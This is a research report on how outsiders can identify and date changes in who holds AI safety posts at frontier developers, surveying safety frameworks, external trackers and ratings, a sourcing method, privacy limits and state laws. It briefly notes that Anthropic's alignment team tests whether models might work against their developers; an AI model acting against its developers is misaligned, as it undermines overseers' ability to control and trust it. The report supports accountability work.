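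The coverage of Coxon did help identify someone who holds a post. Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, identified Hubinger as the company's alignment science lead. Anthropic's 2024 announcement made the Alignment Science team responsible for developing some safety measures and for testing whether models might work against their developers, so the team's lead very likely holds a safety post. Stanciuc's article shows that Hubinger had the job on 9 September 2026, but not when he got it.

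### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body with safety duties, so its trustees also hold safety posts, even though they are not on the staff. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic regularly briefs the trustees on model training, test results and risks.

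Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The Information mentioned the move in an article about a plan to give Anthropic's founders extra voting rights. His departure left the trust with three members instead of its usual five, so another seat must already have been empty. The article may not have been the first public report, since Anthropic had reason to publicise such a prominent appointment.

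Appointments to Anthropic's board are easier to follow. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director, Anthropic published an announcement with a quotation from its president, Daniela Amodei, and a summary of his career. It published much less about Kaplan's appointment. Narasimhan also appears in Palazzolo's list of board members from May 2026. His appointment was a change in a safety post too, because the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and receives quarterly updates on reported violations.

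### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company draws up a response plan when a model's test results reach an alert threshold, a warning level set below the point of serious danger. Corporate governance bodies then review and approve the plan. The framework lists Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as examples. Because these are only examples, an outsider cannot tell in advance which committee will make a given decision, and the framework does not name any committee's members.

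Google DeepMind named some of its council leaders in an April 2025 blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. This made Google DeepMind more open about its councils than OpenAI has been about its Safety Advisory Group.

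But the post was about research and did not announce any appointments. It shows who led the councils in April 2025, but not when they started or who the other members were. It also identifies the leaders by their main jobs, which makes the list hard to keep current. If Ibrahim stopped being chief operating officer, she might remain co-chair or hand the role to her successor, and a press release about the operating job would probably not mention the council.

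No dated change in the leadership of either council since April 2025 has been established. Demis Hassabis's reported departure as chief executive in August 2026 is not in itself such a change, because the February 2025 framework assigns approval of response plans to governance bodies and gives the chief executive no separate step. A new chief executive could reorganise the councils or replace their leaders, but outsiders would need separate evidence of that, and news coverage of a change of chief executive is unlikely to report who sits on a company's internal committees.

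### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

These four companies also published frameworks in 2025. None named an individual as responsible for catastrophic risk, though some described the decision-makers in more detail than others. Later revisions may have changed these arrangements.

**Amazon** was the most specific about job titles. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 required the team that tests a model to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then had to approve the safeguards before release. Outsiders can match these titles to people named in business news. On 17 December 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced that Rohit Prasad, the senior vice president in charge of its artificial general intelligence group, would leave at the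 end of the year. Peter DeSantis, another senior vice president, would lead a new organisation that included the group.

Prasad's duty to receive these test reports probably passed to DeSantis, although Amazon could have given it to someone below him. If it did pass to DeSantis, this is one of the few times when the public learned of a change in a safety post before it took effect. Amazon was announcing a reorganisation of its AI, chip and quantum computing work, so only a reader who compared the announcement with the framework would have noticed the side effect on the safety duty.

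**Microsoft**'s *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, assigns the decision on whether to release a high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, but the framework does not specify whether she is one of those officers. Because executives can delegate the decision, it could pass to a different person without any change of title, which makes changes even harder to see. No change in these posts has been established. The nearest documented case came to light in March 2023, when the newsletter Platformer revealed that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which worked on the responsible design of AI products.

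**Meta**'s *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was vaguer, leaving a leadership team to ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve a model. Without a list of the team's members, outsiders cannot tell which departures affect it. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. She was senior enough to have had a part in such decisions, but the framework gave her post no duties, so on that evidence her departure can't be counted as a change in a safety post.

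**xAI**, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each main area of danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model. Outsiders could easily follow who held these duties if xAI published the owners' names, but the framework did not name them.

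The best-documented departures at xAI came from a different part of its safety work. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of the company's small safety team, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, had recently announced on X that they were leaving. CNN was covering public anger over Grok's production of sexualised images of real people, and might not otherwise have reported the departures. It is not known whether Stark or either of the others was also a risk owner. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February, the same week Sharma left Anthropic. Tech Brew noted that they also said goodbye on X, but neither is known to have held a safety post.

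| Developer | Post | Holder named? | Last known change | First public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, in October 2024; not confirmed since | Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish, October 2024 | Anthropic, 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Head of Responsible Scaling | Not established | Anthropic advertised the new post, October 2024 | Anthropic, 15 October 2024 |
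| Anthropic | Head of safeguards research | Successor not established | Mrinank Sharma left, 9 February 2026 | His letter on X, the same day |
| Anthropic | Alignment science lead | Evan Hubinger, in September 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic | Seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, for some trustees | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left, August 2026 | The Information or earlier |
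| Google DeepMind | Leader of the AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, in April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Google DeepMind | Co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, in April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | Senior vice president for the model development team | Title only in the framework; the company names its executives elsewhere | Rohit Prasad left and Peter DeSantis took over his group, December 2025 | Andy Jassy, 17 December 2025 |
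| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Leadership team that approves models | No | Not established | Not established |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Risk owners | No | Not established | Not established |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Head of product safety | Successor not established | Vincent Stark left, by January 2026 | His post on X |

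## Who tracks these changes from outside, and what they record

No known tracker keeps a continuous public register of AI safety posts and who holds them. A tracker is a person, organisation or automated service outside the AI developers that keeps a public record of what the developers do. Some trackers follow the text of safety frameworks, some rate companies' practices, and some follow people. Frameworks seldom name anyone, so trackers that work from them usually miss changes in who holds a role. Journalists have reported many of these changes, but no single outlet has reported most of them.

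### Documents

METR, whose survey covered the twelve published frameworks, also keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists each company's framework and the dates when the company published and last updated it. In December 2025 the index also listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so. By June 2026 METR had added version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had already issued version 3.2 at the end of April.

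An entry in the index changes only when a company issues a new document. Anthropic's policy does not name its Responsible Scaling Officer, so the index could not have recorded Jared Kaplan's appointment to the role.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the watchdog group's Watchtower dashboard, which lists both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Including violations makes it potentially more useful for tracking safety roles than a list of policy changes alone. If Anthropic left its safety officer role vacant after promising to maintain it, the group could list that as a violation. But someone would first have to discover the vacancy, which comparing two versions of the policy would not reveal. It is unclear how often the group updates the dashboard.

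Software can do this kind of monitoring quickly. On 24 May 2026, an automated service logged a change to OpenAI's page on its approach to safety, the same day the change took effect. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) records that OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback and modified three others, and rates the change as low severity. Developers don't list their role-holders on a web page, so a service like this has no text to compare. If they did, it could report a replacement within a day.

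### Company practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest and most regular of the ratings. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. Its staff gather public documents and survey each company, and outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in six areas. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine, and its seven experts graded evidence from before 3 June.

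The indicator relevant to safety posts is Risk Governance, which belongs to the index's area for safety frameworks and covers whether companies "establish clear risk ownership", among other things. The index also has an area called Governance and Accountability, but its four indicators concern a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The institute publishes no separate grade for Risk Governance. Each expert decides how much weight to give it against three other indicators, so Anthropic's B- for its safety framework also reflects how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks.

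The evidence the Future of Life Institute gives its experts is more useful than the grades. A table lists who makes decisions, who advises and who provides oversight under each company's framework. It shows that Meta's April 2026 framework is more specific than its February 2025 one, and lets the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether to approve a model. Outsiders can try to match those titles to people, as they can with Amazon's. For Google DeepMind, the institute found no role explicitly identified as the decision-maker, even in the April 2026 version of its framework, and recommended that the company establish an executive risk officer.

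The index occasionally names people in safety roles. The survey covers the name, mission and size of companies' technical safety teams, but OpenAI also named the leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment. It listed preparedness among its subteams and projects but did not name its Head of Preparedness. The institute published OpenAI's answer in July 2026, the month of the company's reorganisation, so it was out of date almost immediately. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described their teams without naming the leaders.

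Another question is whether a company has an emergency plan with "a named incident commander", but a company can answer yes without disclosing the name. The index can also include a departure as evidence on another topic. The experts cited OpenAI's alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister when they assessed how the company treats people who raise concerns.

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, examines frameworks in finer detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores. The scores cover only the frameworks, not what companies do in practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had reproduced the criteria word for word the previous summer, along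 with an earlier set of scores. Three of the criteria concern safety posts.

The risk owners criterion asks for "clearly defined risk owners for every key risk identified and tracked". Microsoft scored highest, at 75%, for delegating authority to designated senior executives, though a high score does not mean the public knows who those executives are. Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 50%. xAI fell from 75% in the July 2025 scores to 25% in the later paper, possibly because it replaced its draft framework in August 2025.

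One criterion is whether a company has "an executive risk officer with sufficient resources". Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The Abu Dhabi company G42 and the Canadian developer Cohere each scored 25% for partial equivalents, and the other nine companies scored zero. The scores are based on the text of company policies, so Anthropic's would still be 75% if Kaplan resigned and the company left the post empty.

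SaferAI also asks whether a company "reports externally on what its governance structure looks like". In July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 75%, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 25%, and xAI scored 10%. OpenAI received its score without publishing a list of its Safety Advisory Group's members.

Stelling and colleagues' scores are somewhat out of date because they assess the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it looks.

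| Developer | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute, governance and accountability, July 2026 | SaferAI, all risk governance criteria | SaferAI, executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 35% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 11% | 0% |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 15% | 0% |
| xAI | D | F | 16% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | 24% | 0% |
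| Amazon | Not rated | Not rated | 22% | 0% |

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs a broader index of openness, intended to be annual. The index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper on the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

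The Stanford team works from a report on each company's flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that, for the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted their own reports and the team wrote the other six. Anthropic's was one of those six. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes details such as how the company's web crawler treats sites that refuse access, but a report about a model would be unlikely to mention a new safety officer. The average score of 40 combines all 100 indicators, so it can't be used as a governance score.

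AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, seems to be dormant. The most recent update that the Future of Life Institute could report in July 2026 was from 15 September 2025. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies in seven weighted categories, such as risk assessment, planning and misuse prevention. None of the categories covers governance or named officers. Anthropic led with 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%.

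### Reporters and newsletters

Journalists have done the most to reveal changes in who holds AI safety roles. They were the first to report six of the twelve changes at OpenAI in the earlier table, and a different outlet broke each one: The Information, Obsolete, Wired, Axios, the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal. None of these outlets is known to keep a running list of safety posts.

Some reporters write regular round-ups of people changing jobs. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) covered a run of moves in June, including the departures of Noam Shazeer and John Jumper from Google. It distinguished between defections to a rival and the absorption of a start-up. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) returned to the subject in August. These articles are about competition for a few very highly paid researchers, so they would be unlikely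 to mention a little-known employee who became chair of an internal safety committee.

News coverage is also better at recording events than ongoing situations. A resignation is news when it happens, but a post that is still empty two months later gives reporters nothing new to write about. Reporters who cover a departure also don't have to find out later who got the job.

### Automated lists of researcher moves

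Keenable SELECT, a web-search service, generates a page in answer to a user's question. In late August 2026 it produced several lists of researchers who had moved between frontier developers since the start of 2025. The lists show what an automated search of the press can and cannot record, but they are poor evidence of how many people moved. Keenable warns that it does not review or verify them.

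Keenable's late-August totals for researcher moves involving frontier AI labs range from 21 to 50. *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) lists 21 moves up to 24 August. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 up to 28 August, after a scan of 6,722 pages that took nine and a half minutes. By that date, Keenable had also produced a list of 50 moves under the same title. The lists of 41 and 50 moves both covered seven companies.

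Keenable's *OpenAI supplied over half of every lab-to-lab researcher move* (2026) lists 31 moves up to 28 August, while the other two lists have 41 and 50. Their different end dates explain almost none of the variation in these counts.

The choice of companies doesn't explain much either. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) covered only five companies and found 33 moves. The list of 21 moves supposedly covered eight companies, but its rows contain only six. All but one of those 21 moves were between the five companies in the longer list.

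Counting rules matter more, but they sometimes narrow the gap between the two lists. The list of 21 included three moves without a definite month, which the rules for the list of 41 would have excluded, so applying the same rules to both would have widened the gap.

Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) found 43 moves up to 30 August, and gives enough detail for a rough breakdown of the 22 it has beyond the list of 21:

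- It has 12 people going from OpenAI to Meta instead of seven, five going from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026 instead of three, and seven leaving the start-up Thinking Machines Lab instead of three. Both lists covered these companies, so the 11 extra moves are probably ones that the shorter list missed.
- It counts five founding researchers who joined Thinking Machines in February 2025. The shorter list has one person joining around then, which accounts for about four more.
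- The other seven or so could come from Apple, which does not appear in the shorter list, from moves in the last week of August, or from more missed reports.

At least half of the difference seems to come from what the search happened to find. This is supported by a case in September, when two users happened to ask the same question about which researchers had moved, where and in what month. Keenable's *Meta pulled in 11 researchers in 2025* (2026) listed 25 moves up to 1 September, and Keenable's *OpenAI to Meta is the busiest corridor of the frontier-lab talent war* (2026) listed 50 up to 10 September. It is hardly plausible that 25 more researchers changed employer in nine days. In between, Keenable's *Meta AI's June–July 2025 raid dominates 64 frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) had listed 64.

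| List | Moves up to | Companies | Notable rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | 24 August | Eight stated, six in the rows | Kept moves without a definite month | 21 |
| Keenable | 27 August | Five | Left out non-technical executives and people with no known destination | 33 |
| Keenable | 28 August | Not established | Named technical researchers only | 31 |
| Keenable | 28 August | Seven | Left out founding hires and moves dated only by year | 41 |
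| Keenable | 28 August at the latest | Seven | Not established | 50 |
| Keenable | 30 August | Seven, including Apple | Counted founding hires | 43 |

The two lists disagree on dates as well as totals. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai moved from OpenAI to Meta in July 2025 according to the list of 21, but in June according to the list of 41. Both lists mix the months when people started with the months when their moves became public, so readers cannot use either to work out how long disclosure took.

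Even a complete list of this kind would miss most changes in safety posts. It would leave out people who change jobs within a company, as Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela did, and those who leave for a non-profit or for no announced employer. Of the twelve changes at OpenAI in the earlier table, it would include only Dylan Scandinaro's arrival from Anthropic. He appears in Keenable's list of 21, but that list has no column for posts. His row gives two companies and a month, and doesn't show that he was the new Head of Preparedness.

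Another row in the same list lists Lilian Weng as returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in July 2026. She is a former head of safety systems, so if the row is correct, anyone following safety posts would want to know her new job, which the list doesn't include. The row's source appears to be a page someone made with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, so one automated summary may be based on another.

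### The nearest thing to a register

The Future of Life Institute's evidence tables are the closest substitute for a register. They use one template for nine companies, and readers can compare editions to see whether a post has been added to a framework or removed from it. But the tables mostly give titles rather than names, and they can miss changes between editions, such as an interim head starting in July and leaving in October.

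The Future of Life Institute could close part of this gap by asking in its survey who holds each post and since when. OpenAI has already shown that a company may be willing to give names. But only five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026, and a company with an awkward vacancy could leave the question blank. For now, a reader who wants a current list has to take the titles from the institute's tables and look for the names in company announcements and the press.

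| Tracker | What it records | Updates | Latest known activity | Would a new role-holder show up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's index | Frameworks and their dates | No known schedule | 2026 | No |
| The Midas Project's Watchtower | Policy changes and violations | No known schedule | Not established | Only if a vacancy broke a promise and someone found out |
| ConductAtlas | Changes to policy pages | Automated | May 2026 | Only if the page named the person |
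| Future of Life Institute's index | Grades, posts by title, survey answers | Twice a year | July 2026 | Occasionally, in survey answers |
| SaferAI's ratings | Commitments in frameworks | Periodic | July 2026 | No, unless the post itself changed |
| Stanford CRFM's index | Transparency about flagship models | Roughly once a year | December 2025 | Unlikely |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices | Apparently stopped | September 2025 | No |
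| Reporters and newsletters | Individual events | As news breaks | Ongoing | Often, but not reliably |
| Keenable's lists | Moves between developers | One-off answers to users | September 2026 | Only after a move from a rival, and often without the post |

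## How to establish and date a change from public sources

No tracker keeps a register of AI safety posts, so anyone who wants to know who holds them has to compile one. The first step is to list the posts and the last confirmed holder of each. The rest is mostly watching a few kinds of source, checking apparent changes, and recording what remains unknown.

### Listing the posts and their last confirmed holders

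METR's list of twelve is a good place to find published safety frameworks. Safety roles usually appear in a framework's governance section or, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in an appendix.

A developer's other documents can add posts to the list. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. These directors are easily overlooked, but they may be among the easiest role-holders to track because Irish companies must report changes of director to a public register. Anthropic promises staff that they can report violations of its policy to at least one executive who is not under the Responsible Scaling Officer. That executive also has an assigned duty, though the policy gives the post no title.

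Each post needs a name and the date a source last confirmed it. The entry for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be "Jared Kaplan, October 2024", since no later source confirms that he still has the job. Fixed terms help in deciding when to check again. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, so a name last confirmed more than a year ago is doubtful even if nobody has reported a change.

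### Watching for a change

**Frameworks.** Anthropic's policy page lists each version with its effective date, often with a redline, a copy that marks the changes. Searching the redline for job titles takes a few minutes. The date on such a page may be later than the change. For example, on 24 March 2026 Anthropic posted a new policy on reporting violations that it had released to staff in February.

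Automated page comparison saves time but produces false alarms. On 4 September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) flagged a change to OpenAI's web page for the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had only replaced a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident with a link to a safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model. The service had saved its previous copy on 2 September, so OpenAI could have made the edit at any time between those dates. Page comparison can only place a change between two saved copies, which may be months apart.

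Leadership pages and company events give people's titles and sometimes a short career history. They mostly cover senior executives, so a missing name is weak evidence that someone has left a safety post.

**Job advertisements** may appear while a post's current holder is still working out their notice, so they do not prove that the post is empty. They are also a poor guide to when a vacancy began. When Rogelberg reported on OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness, the previous holder had been gone for about nine months.

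**Professional profiles and filings** are at opposite ends of the range for reliability, but few filings cover safety posts.

### Confirming it

A second source is useful only if it is independent of the first. The many articles that repeated the Financial Times story about OpenAI's Preparedness team count as one source. A post by the role-holder together with a statement from a company spokesperson is much better evidence, because the role-holder and the company each know about the change independently.

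The next step is to ask the company, a step journalists sometimes skip. Constantin published an article on the Preparedness team on the evening of 17 August without asking OpenAI for comment, and by the following afternoon the company had issued a denial and provided a name.

It is better to ask a company who holds a particular post today, since what date, and who held it before, because the answer to a broader question may not cover that post. OpenAI's denial, for example, did not cover its Head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro. Companies may ignore such a question from a member of the public. If so, the record should include the date of the question and the lack of a reply, which is not evidence of a vacancy.

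Unknowns should be recorded too, because a blank field might mean that nobody looked. An entry such as "no successor found, searched 5 December 2026" saves the next person some work.

### What goes into a record

A useful record has fields for the post, the old and new holders, the type of change, the effective date, the first public date, the sources and the level of confidence. The type is one listed in the definition of a personnel change, such as a reassignment or a vacancy. A reorganisation that affects three posts needs three records. The first public date is the date of the earliest public source, which often appeared before the article that brought the change to wider attention. Either date should be a range if the evidence doesn't establish the exact day.

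This scale ranks evidence by who vouches for the change:

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company announces the change | Anthropic naming Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 2 | The role-holder or a company spokesperson confirms it on the record | OpenAI's spokesperson identifying Sandhini Agarwal as chair of the Safety Advisory Group |
| 3 | A reporter quotes an internal document | Wired on the July 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI |
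| 4 | A reporter relies on unnamed sources | The Wall Street Journal's first report of OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals |
| 5 | Someone edits a profile or web page without explanation | A job title that gains the word "former" |

As a rule of thumb, evidence at level 1 or 2 justifies high confidence if nothing contradicts it. Level 3 or 4 alone justifies medium confidence, and an edited profile alone justifies low confidence. Each field needs its own rating, because a source can be strong evidence for one field and weak evidence for another. For example, Sam Altman's post about hiring Scandinaro is excellent evidence of who got the job, but it doesn't establish the day he started.

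A source's rank on the scale can't settle a dispute. OpenAI's denial about its Preparedness team ranks above a newspaper's unnamed sources, but the company had an interest in how the story made it look. The entry should read "disputed" and give both accounts.

### Dating Candela's move

Nobody published an exact date for Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's departure as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness in 2025, which makes it a good test of the method. The newsletter Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that he had announced the move on LinkedIn "yesterday" and that OpenAI had released its new framework around noon "today". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, so Candela posted on 14 April.

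He wrote that he had become an intern "three weeks ago". Counting back 21 days gives 24 March, a Monday and so a plausible start date. But he may have rounded to the nearest week, in which case he started between 21 and 27 March and the disclosure lag was 18 to 24 days.

OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a recorded conversation with Candela that the company posted on 25 July, supports this estimate. It describes his internship as lasting three months. Three months from 24 March is late June, which fits the host's question about his "first few weeks" as head of recruiting.

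The same conversation casts doubt on when Candela stopped running preparedness. He recalled thinking about a change at the "end of last year, as I was wrapping up my stint on preparedness". Read literally, this would mean his work there ended around December 2024. If he gave up the post on 31 December, the lag was 104 days.

That reading may be wrong, because the transcript is rough and at one point gives OpenAI's name as "OpenHouse". The host also remembered that Candela helped at an event in February, and that she was touched he came because the preparedness team was so busy. This suggests she thought he was still on the team. He may have spent several months handing over his work. The best estimate is still 24 March, but 21 days is closer to a minimum than a midpoint.

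In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), published on 24 March, Altman described larger roles for Mark Chen, Brad Lightcap and Julia Villagra but did not mention the preparedness post. If Candela had already left or was about to, the company had an obvious opportunity to announce his move.

| Field | Entry | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | None |
| Old holder | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | None |
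| New holder | None named until Dylan Scandinaro, 3 February 2026 | Who coordinated the technical work in between is unknown |
| Type of change | Reassignment, then vacancy | OpenAI may instead have abolished the post and later recreated it |
| Effective date | About 24 March 2025 | 21 to 27 March for the internship; he may have handed over preparedness earlier |
| First public date | 14 April 2025 | He may have edited his profile before posting |
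| Disclosure lag | About 21 days | 18 to 24 days from the start of the internship; longer if he handed over earlier |
| Sources | His LinkedIn post; OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted by Obsolete; OpenAI's July 2025 conversation | The first two are level 2; the third is a company recording, but its transcript has errors |
| Confidence | High that he left the post; medium on the date; low on who took over his duties | |

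Later coverage can date a change less accurately than earlier coverage. In December 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* said Candela had announced in July 2025 that he was moving from preparedness to recruiting, omitting his internship in between. Anyone who relied on the article would think the post had been empty for about five months, rather than nine, when OpenAI began its search.

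### Common errors

Job titles in profiles and press reports are often outdated or inflated. When Aleksander Mądry left OpenAI in 2026, the trade article *OpenAI taps Salesforce veteran for VP of global partnerships* called him one of the company's top safety experts and mentioned that he had been head of preparedness. A hasty reader could date his departure from that post to 2026, though he had left it in July 2024.

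Headlines can give the same person very different titles. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, he was a "safety staffer" in the headline of Constantin's article and OpenAI's "Safety Head" in Sputnik's. OpenAI had named Saachi Jain as its head of safety less than two months earlier, so a record based on Sputnik's headline would wrongly list Robinson as leaving that post.

A researcher's exit should count as a change of post only if a company document assigned the person a duty that someone else must now perform. Robinson wrote safety reports, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not assign that task to a post, so the cautious entry for his exit is "possible change, post not established". For most researchers who resign, the evidence that they held a safety post is even weaker.

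A count of departures is hard to interpret without the size of the group. The best-known estimate for OpenAI includes the group's size. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left in 2024. He said the group originally had about 30 people and that about 16 remained, which implies about 14 departures, or 47%.

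Both numbers came from Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, four months before the article. He still had friends at the company but could no longer see for himself who came and went. He was also a public critic of OpenAI, which doesn't make his figures wrong but is a reason to want a second source. Goldman named ten people who had left. Adding Kokotajlo makes 11, which leaves about three departures unnamed. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record and, in the statements Goldman quoted, neither disputed the figures nor offered others.

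Small errors in the estimate would make little difference. If 17 of 28 members remained, 39% had left, and if 15 of 32 remained, 53% had left. The definition of the group matters more. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo's 16 included new hires, or how he classified people who had moved to other teams but continued similar work. The figure is best treated as an informed insider's estimate for August 2024, and it shouldn't appear in an account of OpenAI's staffing today without that date.

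Readers could learn little about safety posts even from an exact count, because nothing in the article indicates that most of the ten people Goldman named held such a post.

The opposite error is to miss a change because nobody left the company, as with Mądry's and Candela's moves within OpenAI. Trackers can avoid this by searching for the post as well as the person, and by periodically checking whether each known holder still uses the title. Company event pages are good for this because they tend to introduce speakers by their current jobs.

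### Limits on using profile data

LinkedIn's user agreement bans using software to scrape or copy profiles. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ Labs, a US appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement, so scraping can be a breach of contract even where it is not a crime. There is little need for scraping to compile a register of safety posts, since one person can check a few dozen profiles by hand.

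Privacy law can apply even to handwritten notes if they go into an organised register. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a name and job title are personal data even if the person has published them. A tracker based in the EU needs a lawful basis for keeping them, usually a "legitimate interest" that it must weigh against the interests of the people listed. It must normally tell those people within a month that it has their data, and they can object or ask for corrections. Exceptions for journalism and academic research vary between EU countries. The UK, where Google DeepMind is based, has similar rules. California's law is looser, as it mainly covers larger businesses and excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves.

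Naming the person who holds a role may be legal but still unfair. The public has a strong interest in knowing who can approve the release of a dangerous model, and people who accept that job can expect some scrutiny. A junior engineer on a review committee has less power and may not have expected any publicity. For such posts, it is reasonable to record a name only if the company or the person has already made the role public, and otherwise to record just the seat.

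Records should also leave out most of what a profile contains. OpenAI's page for the July 2025 conversation describes Candela as a triathlete and a devoted paella cook, details that don't belong in a register. Reasons for leaving need more care, particularly after a dismissal. A record of Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI should give her post and the dates, but it can omit the accusation, which she denies.

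## Whether US state AI laws require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but none requires a developer to announce that someone has left or taken over a safety post. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer that makes an important change to its safety framework to publish the revised version within 30 days. A personnel change triggers that duty only if it changes the framework in an important way. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to give the state the names of three contacts, but the state will leave those names off its public list. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, in which auditors must assess whether a developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough power.

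### Is the company a large frontier developer?

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total.

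A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. But it doesn't need a safety framework, so a personnel change there can't make one out of date. OpenAI evidently considers itself covered by the framework requirement, since it has written one for California's law.

### Does the framework name a person, a title or a function?

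Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code (reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects. The subject closest to staffing is (a)(9), which requires the developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the rest. The developer can do this by naming a person, giving a title, or writing that "senior leadership" reviews the results. Most of the frameworks described earlier use titles, committees or functions.

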